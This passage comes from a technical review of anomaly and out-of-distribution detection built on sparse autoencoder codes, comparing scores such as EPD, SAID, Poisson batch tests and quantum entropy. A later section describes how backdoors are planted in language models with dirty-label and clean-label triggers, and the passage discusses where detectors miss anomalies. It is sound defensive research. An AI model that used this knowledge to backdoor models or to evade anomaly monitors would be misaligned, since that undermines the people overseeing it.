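SAE codes may still help explain why an input was flagged. Karmacharya and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label each latent using the 25 training images that activated it most. The model then judged whether the labels of an image's most active latents fitted the image. The labels fitted normal images more often than OOD images, and the gap was larger in later layers.

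This is partly due to the test's setup, because the labels describe ImageNet photographs and are likely to fit other ImageNet photographs better than chest X-rays. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the labels would help someone distinguish a real anomaly from a false alarm.

### How activation is divided among a class's latents

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) also uses the average code of each class, which it calls the class activation profile. Its SAE has 7,680 latents with $k = 128$ and takes as input the vector in which ViT-B/16 summarizes the whole image. For each class, the method keeps only the 15% of latents with the highest averages, and these 1,152 latents form the class's core.

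Let $M$ be the core of the predicted class, $z$ the new image's code and $\mu$ the class average. They first turn both into shares of the core's total activation:

$$P_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_{j \in M} z_j}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_{j \in M} \mu_j}$$

The score, energy profile divergence (EPD), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{EPD} = \sum_{i \in M} P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

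It is zero if the core latents activate on the image in the same proportions as in the class average, and it grows as the proportions diverge.

Suppose a class has four core latents with average values of 8, 4, 2 and 2. The table compares EPD with cosine similarity for three images.

| Image | Core latents | One latent outside the core | EPD | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual strength | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
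| Flat | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Half strength, plus a foreign latent | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |

The first image activates everything at half strength, which affects neither score. In the third image, the strongest latent is one the class hardly uses. The cosine similarity falls sharply, but EPD stays at zero because the formula leaves out everything outside the core.

EPD therefore doesn't measure novelty. A foreign latent can raise it only indirectly, by taking one of the 128 places in the code from a core latent, and the effect is the same whether the foreign latent fires often or has never fired before. Suppose the core latents that remain active keep their usual proportions to each other but account for only a share $q$ of the class profile. EPD is then $\log(1/q)$, which is 0.22 for $q = 0.8$ and 0.69 for $q = 0.5$.

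### Results of energy profile divergence

Oh and colleagues used five of SAID's eight OOD sets, leaving out the digits, clothing and medical images. On ViT-B/16, EPD had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, the next best method in the main comparison. EPD's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.873 compared with 0.876. Nearly all of its FPR95 advantage came from the three sets that differ most from ImageNet.

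The lead of 2.4 percentage points is probably somewhat inflated, because Oh and colleagues tried twelve combinations of dictionary size and $k$ and chose the one with the lowest FPR95 on the benchmark. Choosing this way requires OOD images. The AUROC varied little between the settings.

EPD's results on other models are weaker. On Swin-T, a transformer that processes images in local windows, EPD had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.867 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. The paper gives conflicting figures for FPR95, where lower is better. In the main text, EPD has 44.0% and the relative Mahalanobis distance has 41.4%, but in the appendix the figures are 43.6% and 43.9%. The results for the individual image sets average to the appendix figures, so a near tie is more likely. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data, EPD had an FPR95 of 45.4% and ViM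 had 40.2%.

Oh and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Swin-T to class profiles with less sharp peaks. EPD had its best AUROC, 0.892, on DINOv2, which has sharper profiles, but they tested no competing methods on that model.

### Familiar latents that fire more weakly

EPD came from observing how OOD images activate the dictionary. The classifier assigns some nature photographs from iNaturalist to ImageNet's "plant pot" class. These photographs clearly activate that class's core latents but barely activate those of an unrelated class, rosehip. Across all classes and several OOD sets, the predicted class's core latents fired more weakly on OOD images than on normal ones, and the activation was spread more evenly, without the usual peak in the top few latents.

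Part of this pattern is unavoidable because the classifier makes its prediction from the same vector that the SAE encodes, so an image it classifies as a plant pot must resemble plant pots in that vector. The weaker, flatter activation is more informative.

The surprisal score and the novelty count ignore how strongly a latent fires, so both will miss an anomaly that consists only of familiar latents firing weakly.

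It is unclear how often this happens. Karmacharya and colleagues write that normal and OOD images activate distinct sets of latents, which suggests that presence does carry information. The two claims are compatible if OOD images activate some of the predicted class's latents and fill the remaining places in the code with others. Neither study reports the novelty count or the surprisal score on its codes, although both would be easy to compute.

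Language models may also behave differently. In Suresh and colleagues' typo experiment, altered texts activated more latents than clean ones. A score that uses only a class's core latents would leave out many of the extra ones.

### Relative strengths or the overall pattern

The two studies disagree about which comparison of codes works best. Cosine similarity did best for Karmacharya and colleagues, but when Oh and colleagues replaced EPD with other distances, cosine was the worst of the three:

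| Comparison with the class profile | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| EPD | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Euclidean distance | 0.853 | 44.8% |
| Cosine distance | 0.814 | 57.5% |

Cosine did especially badly on the three easier sets, with an FPR95 of 47.9%, compared with 24.8% for EPD. On the two harder sets, cosine had a slightly higher AUROC than the Euclidean distance.

Oh and colleagues conclude that how activation is distributed across latents matters most, whereas Karmacharya and colleagues emphasize which latents are active. These explanations overlap, because cosine similarity also depends on the latents' relative strengths and ignores only their overall magnitude. Repeating the test with all active latents set to 1 would show whether knowing which latents are active is enough. Chen and colleagues did much the same on language models, with mixed results.

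Differences between the dictionaries may explain part of the disagreement. SAID's codes have up to 384 active latents out of 2,048, while Oh and colleagues' codes have 128 out of 7,680. In a sparser code, two normal images of the same class probably share fewer latents, so their cosine similarity to the class average varies more. This is consistent with SAID improving as $k$ increases. SAID also averages four layers, which would reduce some of the noise. No one has tested both scores on the same codes.

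### The gain from the SAE and the gain from extra layers

Unlike most of its competitors, SAID uses SAE codes instead of raw features and four layers instead of one. Intermediate layers can help even without an SAE. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found rich and varied signals of distribution shift in the intermediate layers of pre-trained models.

Karmacharya and colleagues examined the layers separately and found that adding intermediate layers to the final one improved SAID on every OOD set, but improved the nearest-neighbour detector even more, whether it used SAE codes or raw activations. Relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes performed worse with the added layers. They still prefer SAID because its absolute results are better, but the nearest-neighbour figures in the main comparison appear to use only the final layer. The fairest test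 would apply SAID's score to raw activations from the same four layers, but they don't report this.

The two studies can be roughly compared on the five OOD sets they share. Several simple detectors have identical results in both papers, so both evidently used the same version of ViT-B/16. The appendix by Oh and colleagues also covers MDS++, an improved Mahalanobis distance that normalizes the raw features first. The averages are as follows.

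| Method | Input | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | SAE codes, four layers | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| MDS++ | raw features, one layer | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| EPD | SAE codes, one layer | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | raw features, one layer | 0.876 | 43.4% |

MDS++ nearly matches SAID without an SAE or extra layers, and it beats EPD on both measures. Oh and colleagues ran MDS++ with their own code, so small differences mean little. Still, the table gives no good reason to think that SAE codes detect OOD images better than well-prepared raw features do. Much of SAID's lead over the older methods could come from the extra layers and from ignoring vector length. Sun and colleagues also found that ignoring length is important for nearest-neighbour detection.

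The SAE can lose useful information. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained classifiers on SAE codes and on the original features, then tested the classifiers on altered images of known classes. With DINOv2, the codes raised accuracy on three of the four altered sets but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic renditions. With ResNet, the codes lowered accuracy on every set, including ordinary ImageNet photographs. SAID's lead is also smallest on a ResNet, so the two results may have the same cause.

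But staying accurate on unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting them. The negative result of Smith and colleagues on language models was also about accuracy, since they tested how well a classifier for harmful prompts generalizes to new kinds of prompts.

### From images to language models

SAID and EPD both need labelled classes and a classifier that assigns each new input to one of them. So does the method in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which changes a medical image's activations along class-specific SAE concepts and checks whether the prediction is stable. A prompt to a language model has no such class. One could replace the classes with clusters of trusted codes, as Chen and colleagues did, but the result then depends on the number of clusters.

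Codes in the image dictionaries also overlap far more. The table shows the average number of active latents that two random codes share, which is $k^2/m$ when each code has $k$ active latents out of $m$.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAID on ViT-B/16, two earlier layers | 2,048 | 128 | 8 |
| SAID on ViT-B/16, two later layers | 2,048 | 384 | 72 |
| Oh and colleagues | 7,680 | 128 | 2.1 |
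| Running example | 16,384 | 64 | 0.25 |

Codes in SAID's later layers share so many latents that their cosine similarity averages over many small matches and mismatches. In a typical language-model dictionary, it may depend on a handful of latents and be much noisier. Comparing a code with the average of many codes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SAID's results with small $k$ are therefore a better guide to language models than its headline figures.

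Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, show that a detector for text can work without class labels. They aim to keep a chatbot on its intended subject, using only examples of that subject as the trusted set. They run each text through Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 or 9 billion parameters, and apply an SAE with about 16,000 latents at each layer. At each layer, they average the codes over the tokens, discard latents that fire very often on general text, and keep the ten strongest that remain.

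They then count how often latent $i$ at one layer occurs in the same text as latent $j$ at the next. Let $C_{ij}$ be that count, $N_i$ the total of $C_{ij}$ over all $j$, $D$ the number of latents and $\alpha$ a smoothing constant. The estimated probability of going from $i$ to $j$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C_{ij} + \alpha}{N_i + \alpha D}$$

The anomaly score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over the 100 pairs of active latents between two neighbouring layers, then averaged over all the layers. It is a co-activation score, except that each pair spans two dictionaries. Both unusual pairings and rare latents raise the score, because a rare latent $j$ has a low probability given almost any $i$. Dividing $p(j \mid i)$ by the overall frequency of $j$, as lift does, would separate the two effects.

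A simpler version of the test addresses whether pairs help. Shaheen and Mendelson listed everything that appeared in the trusted texts and scored new texts by how much of their content was on the list. With single latents, this ranks texts at each layer exactly as the novelty count does, because every text has ten active latents. The figures are averages over twelve combinations of trusted and OOD data.

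| Listed items | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.845 | 44.5% |
| Pairs across two layers | 0.916 | 39.0% |
| Triples across three layers | 0.913 | 40.5% |

Pairs clearly beat single latents here, which is encouraging for co-activation scores. But a list of pairs also detects rare latents, since most pairs that include one will be missing from the list. Pairs might therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, over the surprisal score, which measures rarity directly. Triples added nothing, probably because the lists fill up with accidental combinations.

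The full score was competitive with a strong existing method on three collections where the trusted and OOD texts are similar in style and differ only in subject or intent. The existing method compares the probabilities that a text gets from the original model and from a copy fine-tuned on the trusted texts. Performance dropped sharply with the smaller model on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 narrowly defined intents, such as particular banking questions. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the drop to the dictionary, saying its latents are too coarse to separate these intents, so many of them activate overlapping sets of latents. If they are right, a better rule for scoring the same codes would not help much, because the codes no longer contain the differences between intents.

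## Scoring a batch of inputs instead of one

All the scores so far are computed from one new input at a time. An operator who can wait for many inputs can also check whether the same rare latent keeps firing across them. This combines evidence across inputs rather than across latents within one input, and it can detect anomalies that look ordinary one at a time.

### Counting a latent's firings across inputs

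Suppose a latent fires on one clean input in 10,000. In a batch of 1,000 new inputs it should fire 0.1 times on average, but it fires on five of them. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution. If $\lambda$ is the expected count, the probability of at least $c$ firings is

$$P(X \ge c) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{c-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $c = 5$, this is about 8 in 100 million. Any of the 16,384 latents in the example dictionary could have produced such a surprise by chance, so we multiply by 16,384, which still gives only about 0.001.

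On a single input, the same firing is weak evidence. In the earlier dictionary with 10,084 latents at this rate, a clean input activates one of them on average, so a thousand clean inputs contain about 1,000 such firings. Each has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, the same as each anomalous firing. But the five anomalous firings all come from the same latent, while the clean ones are spread over 10,084.

The table shows the minimum number of times a latent must fire in 1,000 inputs to be flagged, with the threshold set so that the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the dictionary is below 1%.

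| Clean firing rate | Expected firings | Firings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 30 |

Pooling inputs helps most with rare latents. Three anomalies are enough to detect a change if they share a latent that otherwise almost never fires, but detecting a change in a latent with a firing rate of 0.01 takes about 20 extra firings.

The calculation treats the clean rate as known, which requires a large trusted set. If the latent fired once in 10,000 trusted inputs, its estimated rate is also 0.0001, but the true rate could easily be several times higher. A fairer test is to compute the probability that at least five of the six total firings would fall in the new batch, which contains one eleventh of the inputs. This probability is 0.00003, or about 0.6 after multiplying by 16,384, so the result is not significant. With 100 firings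 in a million trusted inputs, the corrected figure is again about 0.001.

The count should also be of inputs, not tokens, because firings within one text are not independent.

### What the batch must contain

The batch has to include several anomalies of the same kind, because if five anomalies each activate a different rare latent, no count stands out. EleutherAI made this point in its first research update on anomaly detection, which distinguished an online setting, where the detector must judge each input as it arrives, from an offline setting, where it can collect many untrusted inputs first. The offline problem is probably easier when a system has few anomalous modes of operation, because there are then many examples of each, but not when there are more modes than examples.

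Waiting for a batch also lets early failures through. A batch test that needs five failures to raise an alarm can't prevent the first four. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to gradually improving a detector as bad behaviour accumulates, and the online setting to a high-stakes problem in which the detector has to catch the first occurrence.

An ordinary change of topic produces the same signal as an anomaly. If there is a solar eclipse this week, five users may ask about it and activate a latent that hardly ever fired on the trusted set. The Poisson test correctly rejects chance as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the firings are harmful. The alarm is still easy to investigate, because it identifies one latent and five inputs that someone can read.

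### Quantum entropy

The batch method with the best results so far looks for an unusual direction in the activations instead of an unusual latent. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced it for data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Johnston and colleagues adapted it to use a trusted set, and EleutherAI credits this version to Jenner.

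The first step is to whiten the new activations, which means rescaling them so that the trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the trusted mean and covariance, a new activation vector $x$ becomes

$$\tilde h = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

The squared length of $\tilde h$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The next step is to compute the covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of the whole new batch after whitening. If the batch resembles the trusted data, $\tilde\Sigma$ is close to the identity matrix $I$. A group of similar anomalies adds variance along the direction that separates them from the normal inputs. The score gives such directions more weight:

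$$Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\text{Tr}(Q)}$$

Here $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction. A direction with normal variance gets a weight of 1, and the direction $v$ with the most variance gets $e^\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, all directions count equally, and the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches $(v^\top \tilde h)^2$, which depends only on $v$. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses this case.

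In the simplified calculation from the section on controlled tests, with 4,096 entries and group means 6.4 standard deviations apart, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.63. If half the batch is anomalous, the variance along the line between the means is about 11 instead of 1. Once quantum entropy scoring identifies that direction, it can separate the groups almost perfectly without labels.

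With fewer anomalies, the direction is harder to find. If a share $f$ of the batch is anomalous, the extra variance is $41 f(1-f)$. By a standard result on large random matrices, a direction stands out from sampling noise only if its extra variance exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of entries and $n$ the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs the threshold is about 2, so at least 5% of the batch must be anomalous. The Poisson test needed only 0.5%, but that figure assumes the dictionary has a rare latent that fires on every anomaly.

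### Results on the Alice and Bob tasks

EleutherAI reported better anomaly detection with methods that evaluate whole batches of test data than with those that consider one test point at a time. Johnston and colleagues reported an average AUROC for quantum entropy of 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.741 and 0.816 for the per-input Mahalanobis distance. These scores all use raw activations, not SAE codes.

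The gap on Mistral is probably smaller than it looks. EleutherAI's first update gives the Mahalanobis distance an average of 0.871 on the same model when scores are combined across layers, as they are for quantum entropy. The table uses those figures. The averages also include the arithmetic tasks, on which both methods were perfect or nearly perfect.

| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy |
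|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.789 | 0.687 | 0.975 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.595 | 0.637 |
| Average, all tasks | 0.741 | 0.791 | 0.871 | 0.936 |

Sentiment and NLI account for about 90% of the improvement on Mistral, and sentiment alone accounts for half of it on Llama. On sentiment, the novelty count did worse than chance even though Llama had learned the second behaviour. The activations there evidently contained a usable signal that the per-input scores missed.

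The tasks suit batch methods unusually well because Bob has a single faulty rule, which plausibly corresponds to one anomalous mode, and because anomalies are not rare in the test data, as Johnston and colleagues note. In deployment, perhaps one input in 10,000 would be anomalous, which is far too few for this method to find the direction in a batch of 1,000.

Access to the whole batch doesn't guarantee better detection. Johnston and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, and scored each input by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two. This averaged 0.828 on Mistral. A variant that repeatedly refits two Gaussians and reassigns the test inputs between them averaged 0.778. Both are below LOF's 0.846, although LOF scores one input at a time. The comparison is rough because the two Gaussian methods have no per-task results combined across layers.

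Better features can also help more than pooling. On NLI with Mistral, LOF on attribution estimates reached 0.925 without using the batch, compared with 0.814 for quantum entropy on activations.

EleutherAI's plots show how a harmless shift could mislead a batch method. On the population task with Mistral, the main direction of variation at layer 16 separated anomalous from normal prompts. The second direction separated the trusted prompts from the normal test prompts, perhaps because the test questions concern smaller cities. If this harmless difference had been larger than the anomalous one, a method that uses the top direction could have ranked prompts by city size.

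When EleutherAI published the update, it still planned to try SAEs. It suggested that Alice-like and Bob-like prompts might activate different latents, in which case sparse codes would help. Alternatively, the model might compute both answers on every prompt and choose between them at the end, in which case the active latents might hardly differ. The later SAE experiments did not include quantum entropy.

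Whitening would also let very rare latents dominate the score on sparse codes, as they do with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. A latent with a clean rate of 0.0001 that fires on five of 1,000 inputs has about 50 times its normal variance, but one with a rate of 0.00001 that fires on a single input has 100 times. This happens constantly in a large dictionary, whereas a single firing is unremarkable under the Poisson test.

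### Ranking latents by how far their averages shift

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, August 2026) applies a batch comparison to SAE codes, but to repair a model rather than to flag inputs. It studies two ways of planting a backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the desired answer. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have that label. On Llama, two existing defences worked fairly well against dirty-label attacks, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. A third defence was weak against dirty-label attacks instead.

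Their own defence starts with a small set of clean calibration inputs and a set of suspicious inputs. For each latent $i$, it computes

$$s_i = \frac{|m_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

where $m_i$ is the latent's average value on the suspicious inputs, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on the calibration inputs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The defence needs to know neither the trigger nor the attacker's target. It resets the $k$ latents with the highest $s_i$ to values from a reference model, either the original pretrained model or a cleanly fine-tuned one. It then decodes the altered code and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latents change.

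Zeng and colleagues tested this on versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with datasets of news topics, film-review sentiment and safety-related instructions. The triggers were a rare token, a natural phrase or a style of sentence. Combining these with the two kinds of attack gave 54 backdoored models. Before the reset, the attacks succeeded on 61% to 100% of triggered inputs. With the pretrained model as the reference, the success rate fell to between 0% and 28%, and accuracy on clean inputs was at most 4.1 percentage points below that of a clean model. With the cleanly fine-tuned reference, the success rate was at most 15.4%.

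These figures are weaker evidence for the ranking than they seem. The paper reports the lowest success rate it found with little loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. Resetting many latents also moves the backdoored model's activations towards those of a clean model, no matter which latents are reset. Resetting the same number of random latents would show how much the ranking contributes.

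A separate analysis using known triggers is more informative about anomaly scores. The table gives the average values of three latents in Gemma models trained on the news data.

| Role of the latent | Clean model, clean input | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the backdoor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Already active, then amplified | 27.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
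| Suppressed by the backdoor | 15.6 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

In dirty-label attacks, latents like the one in the top row were the most common type, making up 47% of the latents with the largest effects on the output. In clean-label attacks, 46% were "mixed", a type that includes the amplified latent. The exact shares depend heavily on the thresholds that define the types, but the difference between the attacks persisted. A novelty count or surprisal score might detect the latent in the top row, but it would miss the amplified latent, which is active anyway, and the suppressed one, which only becomes less active. The shift $s_i$ can detect all three.

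Like the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, the shift has a problem with zero variances. With a small calibration set and a tiny $\epsilon$, latents that fired once by chance could fill the top of the ranking. A minimum standard deviation, or the Poisson test for latents that rarely fire, would prevent this.

### From shifted latents to suspicious inputs

The ranking shows which latents have changed across a batch, but not which inputs are responsible. To find those, one can keep the sign of each shift and score every input by how far it deviates in the same direction:

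$$S(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \frac{m_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \cdot \frac{z_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose a latent averages 15 on clean inputs with a standard deviation of 5, and a trigger reduces it to zero. If half the inputs in a batch contain the trigger, the batch average is 7.5, a shift of −1.5 standard deviations. Each triggered input deviates by −3 standard deviations, so the latent adds (−1.5) × (−3) = 4.5 to its score. The latent adds nothing, on average, to a clean input's score. If only 1% of the inputs contain the trigger, the shift is −0.03, and the latent may not be among the top $k$.

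A ratio of firing rates suits rare latents better. An input's score increases by $\log(\text{batch rate}/\text{trusted rate})$ for each active latent that passes the Poisson test. The latent that fired on five of 1,000 inputs adds $\log(0.005/0.0001)$, or 3.9 nats, to the score of each of those five. The many clean inputs with some other rare latent active get no increase from it, although the ordinary surprisal score would give them 9.2 nats.

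Each input should be scored using batch rates computed from the other 999 inputs, so that it doesn't count as evidence against itself. Otherwise, a latent that fires on only one input in the batch would have a batch rate of 0.001, ten times a trusted rate of 0.0001, purely because of that input. In the example, each of the five inputs still has the other four as evidence, and its score falls only slightly, to 3.7 nats.

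No published work appears to have scored inputs this way with SAE codes. Llama's sentiment task would be a good first test, because both SAE scores failed there on single prompts while quantum entropy detected a signal in the raw activations.
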